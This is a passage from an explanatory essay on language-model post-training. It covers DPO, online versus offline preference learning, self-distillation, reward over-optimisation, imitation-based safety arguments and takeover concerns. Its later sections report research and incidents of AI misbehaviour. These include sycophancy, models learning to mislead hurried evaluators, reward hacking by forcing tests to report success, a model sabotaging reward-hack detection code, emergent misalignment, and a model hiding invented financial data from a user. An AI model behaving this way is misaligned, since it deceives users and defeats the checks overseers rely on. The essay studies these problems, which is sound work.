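$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

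$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$ turns the reward model's loss into a loss on the policy itself:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

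Suppose the reference model gives both answers in a pair a probability of 0.02, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Before training, the policy equals the reference and the loss is 0.693. If training raises the preferred answer to 0.04 and lowers the other to 0.01, the policy implies that raters choose the preferred answer two thirds of the time, and the loss falls to 0.405.

The loss is the same if the preferred answer *falls* to 0.01 and the other falls to 0.0025, because the loss depends only on their ratio. Almost three percentage points of probability have then moved to answers that no rater has seen. So DPO lets a developer train a model on comparisons without reinforcement learning, but, as with SFT, the loss does not control what happens to answers outside the dataset.

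### The same optimum, but different results

Swamy and colleagues start from the premise that, in theory, RLHF should have no advantage over DPO when both use the same comparisons. A reward model is derived entirely from the comparisons it was trained on, so it can't contain more information about human preferences than they do. Answers that the policy samples afterwards add no information about those preferences either, because their labels come from the reward model.

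The paper then proves a stronger result. DPO and RLHF end at the same policy, however few comparisons there are, if the reward models and the policies can express the same set of rewards, training finds the exact optimum, and the policy class contains the ideal solutions. The first assumption has some basis in practice, because developers usually build the reward model from the same network as the policy and replace only the last layer.

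A related theorem concerns SPIN, which trains a model to prefer each demonstration to one of the model's own answers. With a linear loss, SPIN's average update is identical to SFT's. The method doesn't distinguish between the model's answers, so the term for them amounts to a policy gradient in which every answer gets the same reward. This gradient averages to zero, so sampling the answers doesn't change the average update.

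Swamy and colleagues tested the theory on the Reddit summaries, using Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned a model on demonstrations (the SFT model), then trained one copy with ordinary (offline) DPO on human comparisons and another copy into a reward model on the same comparisons. For online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and used the top and bottom summaries as the new pair. Both versions of DPO started from the SFT model and used the same optimiser, settings and number of steps.

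Online DPO clearly beat offline DPO with GPT-4o as the judge, and its lead stayed at about 10 to 12 points of win rate with fewer human comparisons. A round of online DPO also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human data, and a second pass of offline DPO did not match that improvement. The extra online round also improved results on the objective that both methods are meant to optimise, so the gain did not come only from matching GPT-4o's preferences.

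### Six explanations for the gap

Since the theory predicts no gap, at least one of its assumptions must fail in practice. Swamy and colleagues consider six explanations.

| Possible explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers are inherently more useful | An argument only: their labels come from the old comparisons, so they contain no new preferences |
| Offline DPO fails to keep the model near the reference | Both versions used the same penalty; in other studies, adding a direct KL penalty to DPO did not fully close the gap |
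| Online training is an easier optimisation problem | The optimiser was the same, and nearly tripling the prompts for online DPO barely helped |
| Reward models can make use of more varied data | An additional online round still helped when all the comparisons came from the SFT model |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers | Supported, but this leaves open why they should |
| A simple reward narrows the search for a policy | Consistent with every result, in their view |

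A test of the fifth explanation compared ordinary reward models, which score a whole answer at once, with the reward that DPO defines through the policy's token probabilities. The ordinary reward models were better at predicting held-out preferences and at picking the best of many new summaries. Both kinds of model had the same starting point and training data, so neither of those could explain the difference.

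The favoured explanation builds on the generation–verification gap, which a maze can illustrate. To check a route, a model needs to learn only that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, and a few examples may be enough. To walk the maze, it has to learn which way to turn in every cell. DPO has the harder task because it expresses its reward through the policy, whose token probabilities have to reflect how well each partial answer can still turn out.

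Neural networks tend to find simple functions first, though researchers still debate why. If the true reward is simple, the reward model should find it, or something near it, from limited data. Reinforcement learning then computes the best policy for that reward. If there are a thousand simple rewards, these two steps together choose among about a thousand policies, whereas offline DPO searches every policy the network can represent. The two-step procedure helps because it rules out policies, even though it adds no new information about what people want.

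The explanation predicts that online training should lose its advantage when checking an output is as hard as writing it. Swamy and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In one, the model had to summarise each post in two words, which leaves little to plan, and an online round improved the win rate by about one point at most. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Checking an output against this reward requires the reference summary, and a model that had the reference could copy it out. On this task, online DPO did not improve results, while another pass of offline DPO improved them slightly.

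Both tests are clever, but neither isolates the cause. Two-word summaries also leave the model few ways to stray from the dataset, so an account based on the model's own answers would predict a small gap there as well. And when the researchers drew all the comparisons from the SFT model's samples, with GPT-4o as the rater, online DPO from the SFT model only roughly matched offline DPO. The offline data was by then already on-policy at the start, which suggests that the source of the answers matters more than their argument allows. (Offline DPO did have the advantage of GPT-4o's own labels, where the online version relied on a model's guess at them.)

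The experiments cover summarisation with fairly small models and only one optimiser. The "online" version drew its samples in a single batch instead of continuously, so it may understate what full reinforcement learning can do. Swamy and colleagues claim only that their explanation has the least evidence against it. If it is right, the gap should vanish with enough comparisons, but they had too few to see this.

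The information argument applies only when a reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons labels the new answers. If people compare those answers, or a program runs unit tests on them, each new label contains information that the old data lacked.

### The same answers in a different order

Google DeepMind researchers reached a different conclusion in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024). They used IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between the two answers in a pair, on four public datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. An 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for human raters, and smaller models learned from its labels. The researchers compared online and offline training at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, so that neither method could win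 just by moving further from that model. Online training reached a higher peak performance on all four datasets, though the difference was small on two.

The benefit of online training depends on learning from answers written by a model close to the current one, not just on seeing more varied answers. Tang and colleagues saved every answer and label from an online run and used them to train a fresh model. Training on this data in the original order reproduces the online run exactly. With the same data in random order, the model did little better than with the original offline dataset, except on chat. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the answers don't have to come from the exact current model.

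This result is evidence against the idea that a simple reward model is the full explanation. The labels in the shuffled data already came from a reward model, and a policy that learned from them still fell short. The two studies used different models and losses, so the result doesn't directly refute the idea, but it suggests that something about the path of training matters that a count of candidate policies leaves out.

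Higher-quality answers didn't close the gap either. When Tang and colleagues built pairs from the best online policy's answers, offline training barely improved on the SFT model. Training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model itself. Comparing two excellent answers may not help a model much if it wouldn't write either of them.

Their measurements also confirm the weakness in the DPO loss described above. Offline training made the policies better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, with 60 to 70% accuracy, but it lowered the probability of the preferred answers. Online policies scored below 50% on the same test but still wrote better answers, so ranking the answers in a dataset is evidently a different skill from writing good ones.

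The researchers then fine-tuned the model on only the better of two answers, without contrasting it with the worse one. On chat, copying the better answer from the fixed dataset worked about as well as copying the better of two fresh samples, or slightly better. On the other datasets in this test, fresh samples still worked better. This time, training on the online data in shuffled order closely matched the online run, so the results of plain copying seem to depend on which answers the model sees but not on when it sees them.

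The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the strongest models of the time. They also argue that offline methods need not do worse, since a developer who keeps updating an offline dataset with new samples is in effect training online.

### When a model's own answers are a poor source

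Some models do better when trained on answers from an existing dataset than on their own. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO, either on answers from a public dataset or on the model's own answers. The same preference model labelled both sets. They measured the length-corrected win rate against reference answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how well models follow general instructions.

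| Model | Before | After DPO on given answers | After DPO on its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B (SFT only) | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama gained three times as much from training on its own answers as from training on given answers. Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own answers, and Phi-2 got slightly worse. But after a first round on given answers, a second round on its own answers raised Zephyr's score from 20.8% to 33.3%, compared with 23.8% after a second round on given answers.

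Sun and colleagues propose that alignment has two stages. A model first needs varied answers to learn what is preferred, and later needs high-quality answers close to what it would write. This fits the idea that exploration requires a model that already succeeds sometimes. It is also a reason to be cautious about general claims that on-policy data is better, including those from the summarisation studies, where every model had first learned from many demonstrations of the task.

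### On-policy training from demonstrations alone

Some methods train a model on its own answers with demonstrations as the only source of human input. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, begin with ordinary SFT and then use PPO with the reward

$$\tilde r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{pre}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{pre}}$ is the pretrained model. An answer scores well if SFT made it more likely. The developer can use prompts that have no demonstrations, which are much easier to collect than good answers.

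In effect, the method moves the model further in the direction that SFT moved it. Suppose SFT raised the probability of a polite answer from 30% to 60% and lowered that of a curt one from 70% to 40%. With the SFT model as the reference and $\beta = 1$, the best policy under this reward gives the polite answer 84% of the time, though no one has judged 84% to be better than 60%. The method relies on the assumption that if some movement away from the pretrained model was good, more will be better. It will also amplify bad habits in the demonstrations as readily as good ones.

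This additional stage often improves the model anyway. It raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's average score on four kinds of test from 30.0 after SFT to 32.4. A Llama model's score on IFEval, a benchmark with checkable instructions, rose from 28.4% to 41.5%, while PPO with a reward model trained on preferences reached only 31.1%. But the same Llama model's score on graduate-level science questions with written reasoning fell from 25.7% to 18.3%.

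*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses the demonstration as a hint. The method is on-policy distillation with the same model as both teacher and student, so it doesn't need a larger model. As the teacher, the model sees the question, a demonstration and an instruction to answer in its own way. As the student, it sees only the question and writes an answer. Training then moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's.

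They also show that the method can be interpreted as reinforcement learning. The implied reward for an answer is the logarithm of how many times more likely the demonstration makes it. This reward is sensible only if the teacher is good at the task and close to the student. Shenfeld and colleagues checked both conditions on a task where a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to choose the right software tool for a request. The model solved 42% of the examples alone and all of them with the matching demonstration in view. The demonstration shows the answer, which makes the second figure less impressive, but the researchers also read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found the reasoning valid in each. The teacher was also closer to the original model than a model trained with SFT was, with a KL divergence of 0.68 against 1.26.

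Across the tests, self-distillation learned new tasks better than SFT and forgot less. When one model learned three skills in turn through self-distillation, it kept the earlier ones, whereas with SFT each skill declined once training on the next began. This supports the view that much of reinforcement learning's advantage in retention comes from training on the model's own text. The method depends on the model making good use of an example in its prompt, so a weak model would be a poor teacher for itself. A follow-up, *iSDFT* (2026), lets the developer choose how closely the student imitates the teacher, with full imitation as one extreme.

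### How developers combine the methods

Recent training recipes combine methods from several cells of the grid. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists three Chinese model families, Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5, whose developers use on-policy distillation in post-training and report substantial gains. It adds that Thinking Machines reproduced the Qwen3 recipe with a fraction of the compute that reinforcement learning would have needed. This is plausible because the teacher model provides feedback on every token.

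The training recipe for Muse Glimmer 30B puts distillation between SFT and reinforcement learning. This order makes sense given the experiments above. SFT gets a weak model started by training it on given answers, and distillation then uses a teacher to correct the model's own text with little compute. Reinforcement learning, which relies on scores, comes last, when the model can already write answers worth comparing. But the recipes for Mellum 2 and Limite 1B differ, so there is no single standard.

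Distillation can fail even with a strong teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports cases where a stronger teacher failed to improve a student that a weaker teacher had helped. A teacher trained on the same data with the same recipe as the student may have little to teach it, even if the teacher is much larger.

### What each argument requires

The arguments for moving beyond SFT ask for different things, and for most of them a developer can stop short of reinforcement learning.

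| Argument | What it calls for | A simpler method that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations don't rank the alternatives | Judgements of answers | DPO on fixed comparisons |
| Judging is easier than writing | Judgements of answers | DPO, or copying the best of several samples |
| Early mistakes lead to later ones | Training on the model's own text | On-policy distillation |
| New training erases old skills | Training on the model's own text | Self-distillation |
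| Copying unfamiliar facts teaches guessing | Tests of what this model knows | SFT on answers chosen after testing the model |
| Nobody can supply a better answer | Repeated sampling and scoring | None, unless repeated best-of-several counts as simpler |

The case in the second row may call for more than DPO alone. If Swamy and colleagues are right, developers can take full advantage of answers being easier to judge than to write only if they train a separate judge and then search for answers it rates highly. That favours some form of online training, though their experiments did this with DPO rather than a policy gradient method.

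The last row is the strongest case for reinforcement learning itself. DPO on a fixed dataset can discover an answer missing from that dataset only by accident, and distillation needs a teacher that already knows the answer. A developer at the frontier has to let the model try, score the attempts, train on the results and repeat. Fine-tuning on the best attempts from each round would also do this, but with a pass-or-fail reward that is essentially REINFORCE. Algorithms such as PPO add to this simple version a way to learn from failures and finer control over the size of each training step.

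## What optimising a learned score puts at risk

A developer who repeatedly samples answers, scores them and trains on the best can find good answers that no demonstrator wrote. The same search finds answers that the score overrates. A rater may mistake confidence for accuracy, or a useless program may pass its unit tests, and training reinforces these answers as readily as good ones. Some researchers see this as a reason to stay close to imitation, since training on demonstrations involves no such search.

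### What a copy would never do

Paul Christiano, who led the backflip study, describes the appeal of imitation in *Against mimicry*, an early post on the website Arbital. He imagines a "copycat", an AI system that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Its main safety advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It won't plan to take over the world unless its user would, and people can see why without understanding how the system works internally.

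Suppose that contractors give a harmful answer to some kind of request once in 10,000 times. A model that imitates them perfectly gives it at the same rate. Now suppose that a developer samples 1,000 of the model's answers to such a request and keeps the one with the highest score, and that the harmful answer scores higher than any other. About 9.5% of these batches contain the harmful answer, and the developer keeps it each time. Selection therefore makes the harmful answer about 950 times as common, even though the model hasn't changed.

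Cohen and Hutter (2025) take the argument furthest in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, so it should be unlikely to take control and then let everyone die.

Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments to the contrary. One is that good prediction requires decisions about what to pay attention to, and the part of the system that makes them might pursue accuracy as a goal and seize resources to achieve it. They reply that this part's decisions have only ever affected a computation that ends when the prediction is made. The simplest model of those effects ends there too, so nothing would lead this part to act on the outside world. Krueger's 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* raises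 a different concern, that because people plan, a model that copies their decisions well has probably learned a planning process of its own. Both sides argue from theory, without experiments.

Christiano himself eventually rejected the copycat's guarantee because it assumes that the system can match the person. In his example, a person stacks blocks in about three seconds 95% of the time and knocks the pile over the other 5%. A robot can knock the pile over exactly as the person does, but it needs ten seconds to stack the blocks. The user wants the robot to stack them slowly, but the person never does that, so it never counts as a match. Knocking the pile over matches the person 5% of the time, so by this measure the best imitation is to fail every time. Language models have a similar problem when they copy a contractor's confident manner without having her knowledge.

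One alternative to imitating people is to have the system choose whatever its overseer would rate most highly. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano suggests that approval suits weak systems, which are unlikely to fool the overseer, while mimicry suits strong ones, which can imitate people well. Real systems may have uneven abilities, and so be able to manipulate a person but not imitate one. As a compromise, he proposes a game in which the system and a person each try to pass for the other while an evaluator tries to tell their work apart. The person must still complete the task, and so learns to do it in a way the system can copy, such as writing out every step of a mathematics solution. But the game can teach only what both players can do in much the same way.

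### Past the peak

Researchers call it over-optimisation when a policy's score keeps rising while the quality of its answers falls. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues observed this by training summarisation policies against one reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and having human labellers judge the summaries. Moderate optimisation produced summaries that labellers liked better, but with much more optimisation, the reward model's scores and the labellers' preferences moved in opposite directions.

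Measuring precisely how answer quality changes as a policy is optimised against a reward model would take a prohibitively expensive number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score during training. Because the gold score defined quality in this experiment, they could see exactly when further training stopped helping.

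For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the policy before optimisation and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data (this $\beta$ is not the penalty coefficient of earlier formulas). The small reward model's own score grew roughly in proportion to $d$. The table uses invented constants, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, and assumes that the small model's score equals $d$.

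| KL divergence from the start | Small reward model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.0 |

A developer who could see only the middle column would think that training was going well throughout.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any that the reward model trained on. If longer answers were better throughout its training data, for example, the reward model gives high scores to answers so long that nobody would want to read them. The researchers had seen policies produce such answers in other experiments. Random error in the reward model doesn't explain the fall. If a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same spread, half of any gain in the score is real, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never declines.

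Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave higher gold scores, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started with a higher gold score, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The researchers tried only two policy sizes.

Methods that drop the separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. The policies' win rates rose and then fell, and Gao and colleagues' formula fitted this pattern too. Correcting for the length of answers did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

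How far a policy can safely move depends on how many comparisons the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the possible gain that grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Raising $K$ beyond about $\log M$ brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. The logarithm makes data an expensive remedy. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\log M$ from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data roughly doubles the distance that a policy can usefully move and raises the limit on its gain by about 40%.

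Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 128 new prompts, the reward model picked from up to 8,192 sampled answers, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold score across different numbers of samples. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the evidence for the square root is weak in that case, though it was stronger with the larger models. The researchers did not use human labels or train a policy. Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than picking the best of several samples for the same improvement, so a developer can't take a limit for PPO directly from these figures.

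### What raters approve of

In these experiments the gold model's scores are correct by definition. Human judgements can be wrong, and a policy can learn to produce answers that people approve of at first but would reject on reflection.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined why assistants tell users what they want to hear. They labelled pairs of answers from Anthropic's comparison data for features such as truthfulness, confidence and agreement with the user's views. Agreement was among the best predictors of which answer people had preferred. A reward model trained on such choices gives higher scores for agreement, and a policy trained on those scores learns to agree even when the user is wrong. The reward model used for Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, scored a well-written endorsement of the user's misconception above a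 bare correction 95% of the time. A fuller correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher almost half the time. The model already flattered users to some extent before reinforcement learning began, and further training increased only some kinds of flattery, so reinforcement learning was not the only cause.

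OpenAI ran into the problem on a much larger scale. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become so flattering that it endorsed users' doubts and impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer at the time, and people often like to hear that they are right. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It had released the update after automated tests and a trial with users looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

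Raters can also approve of wrong answers because they can't spot the errors. Suppose a model is right half the time and raters approve of every right answer and 40% of the wrong ones. Its approval rate is 70%. If the model learns to be right 60% of the time, approval rises to 76%. If it instead learns to present its mistakes so well that raters approve of 70% of them, approval rises to 85%. Training on approval therefore favours the second change unless the first is much easier to learn.

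Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, and asked people to judge the results within a few minutes. After RLHF, people approved of more answers, but the models were no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programs. Although nobody had set out to make the models deceptive, they selected or invented evidence for wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tended to run. Evaluators with more time would presumably have caught more of the errors, but people can't judge some work however long they have. The post *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* gives the example of an AI system proposing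 to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances" to a supervisor who has no idea what the phrase means.

### Cheating a program

A verifiable reward replaces an easily swayed rater with a program, but the program can be wrong too. A pass-or-fail reward can teach a model to guess, as the research on abstaining showed. It can also teach a model to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model rewarded for passing a set of tests might write code that makes the test program exit early and report success.

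In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns such tricks. They gave a pretrained model documents describing the tricks, then applied reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because the tricks worked on them. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on tests unrelated to passing unit tests. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

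RLHF on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. It worked better to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but mostly did not go on to misbehave elsewhere. The researchers suggest that a pretrained model associates cheating with other bad conduct, and that permission breaks the association. The documents made cheating much more likely, so the study shows how cheating can lead to other misbehaviour but not how often it does.

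By 2026 the concern had moved from experiments to incidents. In July, OpenAI agents compromised systems at the AI platform Hugging Face, which The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) describes as the start of closer scrutiny of AI laboratories. In September, OpenAI published six reports of other misbehaviour during training or evaluation. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* says one model had left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. OpenAI presented these as individual cases that don't show how common such behaviour is. They also don't establish that a faulty reward caused it.

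In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it can't yet make them as rigorous for AI models as the similar documents used in aviation and nuclear power.

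Several of the guidelines follow from the problem of optimising a faulty score. The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that, under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding hacks, check training tasks both by hand and with AI agents, and penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. They should also keep a model's written reasoning hidden from automated graders. If graders could see it, training would reward reasoning that looks good to them, and people who later check it for cheating would learn less. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's later use.

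OpenAI had by then halted this kind of training for its most capable models. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that the company resumed it on 1 October with extra safeguards and no internet access. In October, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. In November, the company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubted whether the September proposal would be enough but thought it would be far better than existing practice if OpenAI fully carried it out.

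### Bad examples

Imitation has risks too, because a model trained to copy text can learn the errors in it. This weakens the case for a rule that applies only to reinforcement learning. When Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) introduced TruthfulQA, the larger models they tested were generally less truthful because they had learned human falsehoods better. For InstructGPT, reinforcement learning rather than supervised fine-tuning raised the score on this test.

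Fine-tuning on examples can also cause bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes and did not mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The original model never gave such answers. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared. Anthropic's researchers saw a similar result when they gave their model permission to cheat. In both studies, one using SFT and the other reinforcement learning, the spread of bad behaviour seems to depend on what the training text implies about the assistant's character.

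The result also undermines the guarantee that a model trained to imitate demonstrators will stay within their limits. The demonstrations contained bad code but no talk of enslaving anyone. The guarantee holds only on prompts where the model predicts its demonstrators well. On other prompts, its behaviour depends on how it generalises.

Developers who read every training example could still miss a problem. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model in its instructions that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. After they fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the lists, it named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misaligned behaviour spread the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The effect mostly vanished when the two models had different base models,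 so it matters more when a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an earlier one with the same base than when a developer copies a competitor's model.

### Keeping part of the protection

The KL penalty is an attempt to combine imitation with optimising a score. It lets training raise a policy's score while keeping the policy close to a reference model trained by imitation. In one respect it enforces imitation better than SFT does, because the penalty is largest when the policy often writes text that the reference model would rarely write.

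But the KL penalty is an average over answers, so it can stay small even when a harmful answer becomes much more common. Raising a harmful answer's probability from one in 10,000 to one in ten, with the other answers scaled down in proportion, adds only about 0.6 to the KL divergence. By comparison, picking the best of 1,000 samples adds 5.9. The reference model also only imitates people. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an imitator's predictions are uncertain in unfamiliar situations, so it gives some probability to many actions that no person would take. A capable optimiser can then take those actions with only a small penalty.

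The measured benefit of the KL penalty is modest. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL divergence, policies trained with the penalty had no better gold scores than those trained without it. The penalty only made training settle earlier, much like early stopping, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. A stronger penalty also did not preserve variety in the summaries from Kirk and colleagues' experiments.

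Early stopping would work perfectly if the developer knew where the peak was. Gao and colleagues could find it using the gold score, but in practice a developer has to ask people to judge samples from the policy as it trains. The developer might be able to use the rule from Aouad and colleagues to estimate roughly where to start checking.

Developers can also use fresh human judgements to retrain the reward model on the kinds of answers that the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting a run into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score, though this is an extrapolation under assumptions they did not test. With the invented constants above and a KL divergence of 20, four rounds would raise the gold score from 1.8 to 4.3. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,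 by Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), offers some direct evidence. They updated their reward models roughly weekly, and crowd workers preferred a policy trained with some fresh comparisons to one trained on the same total number of comparisons, all of them older.

New judgements bring the reward model closer to its raters, but they don't correct the raters' own mistakes. The thumbs-up ratings that helped make GPT-4o worse were fresh human judgements, and more ratings from the hurried evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study would have rewarded the same persuasive mistakes. A developer needs raters with more time, more expertise or better checking tools to catch those errors, which removes some of the saving that made judging attractive.
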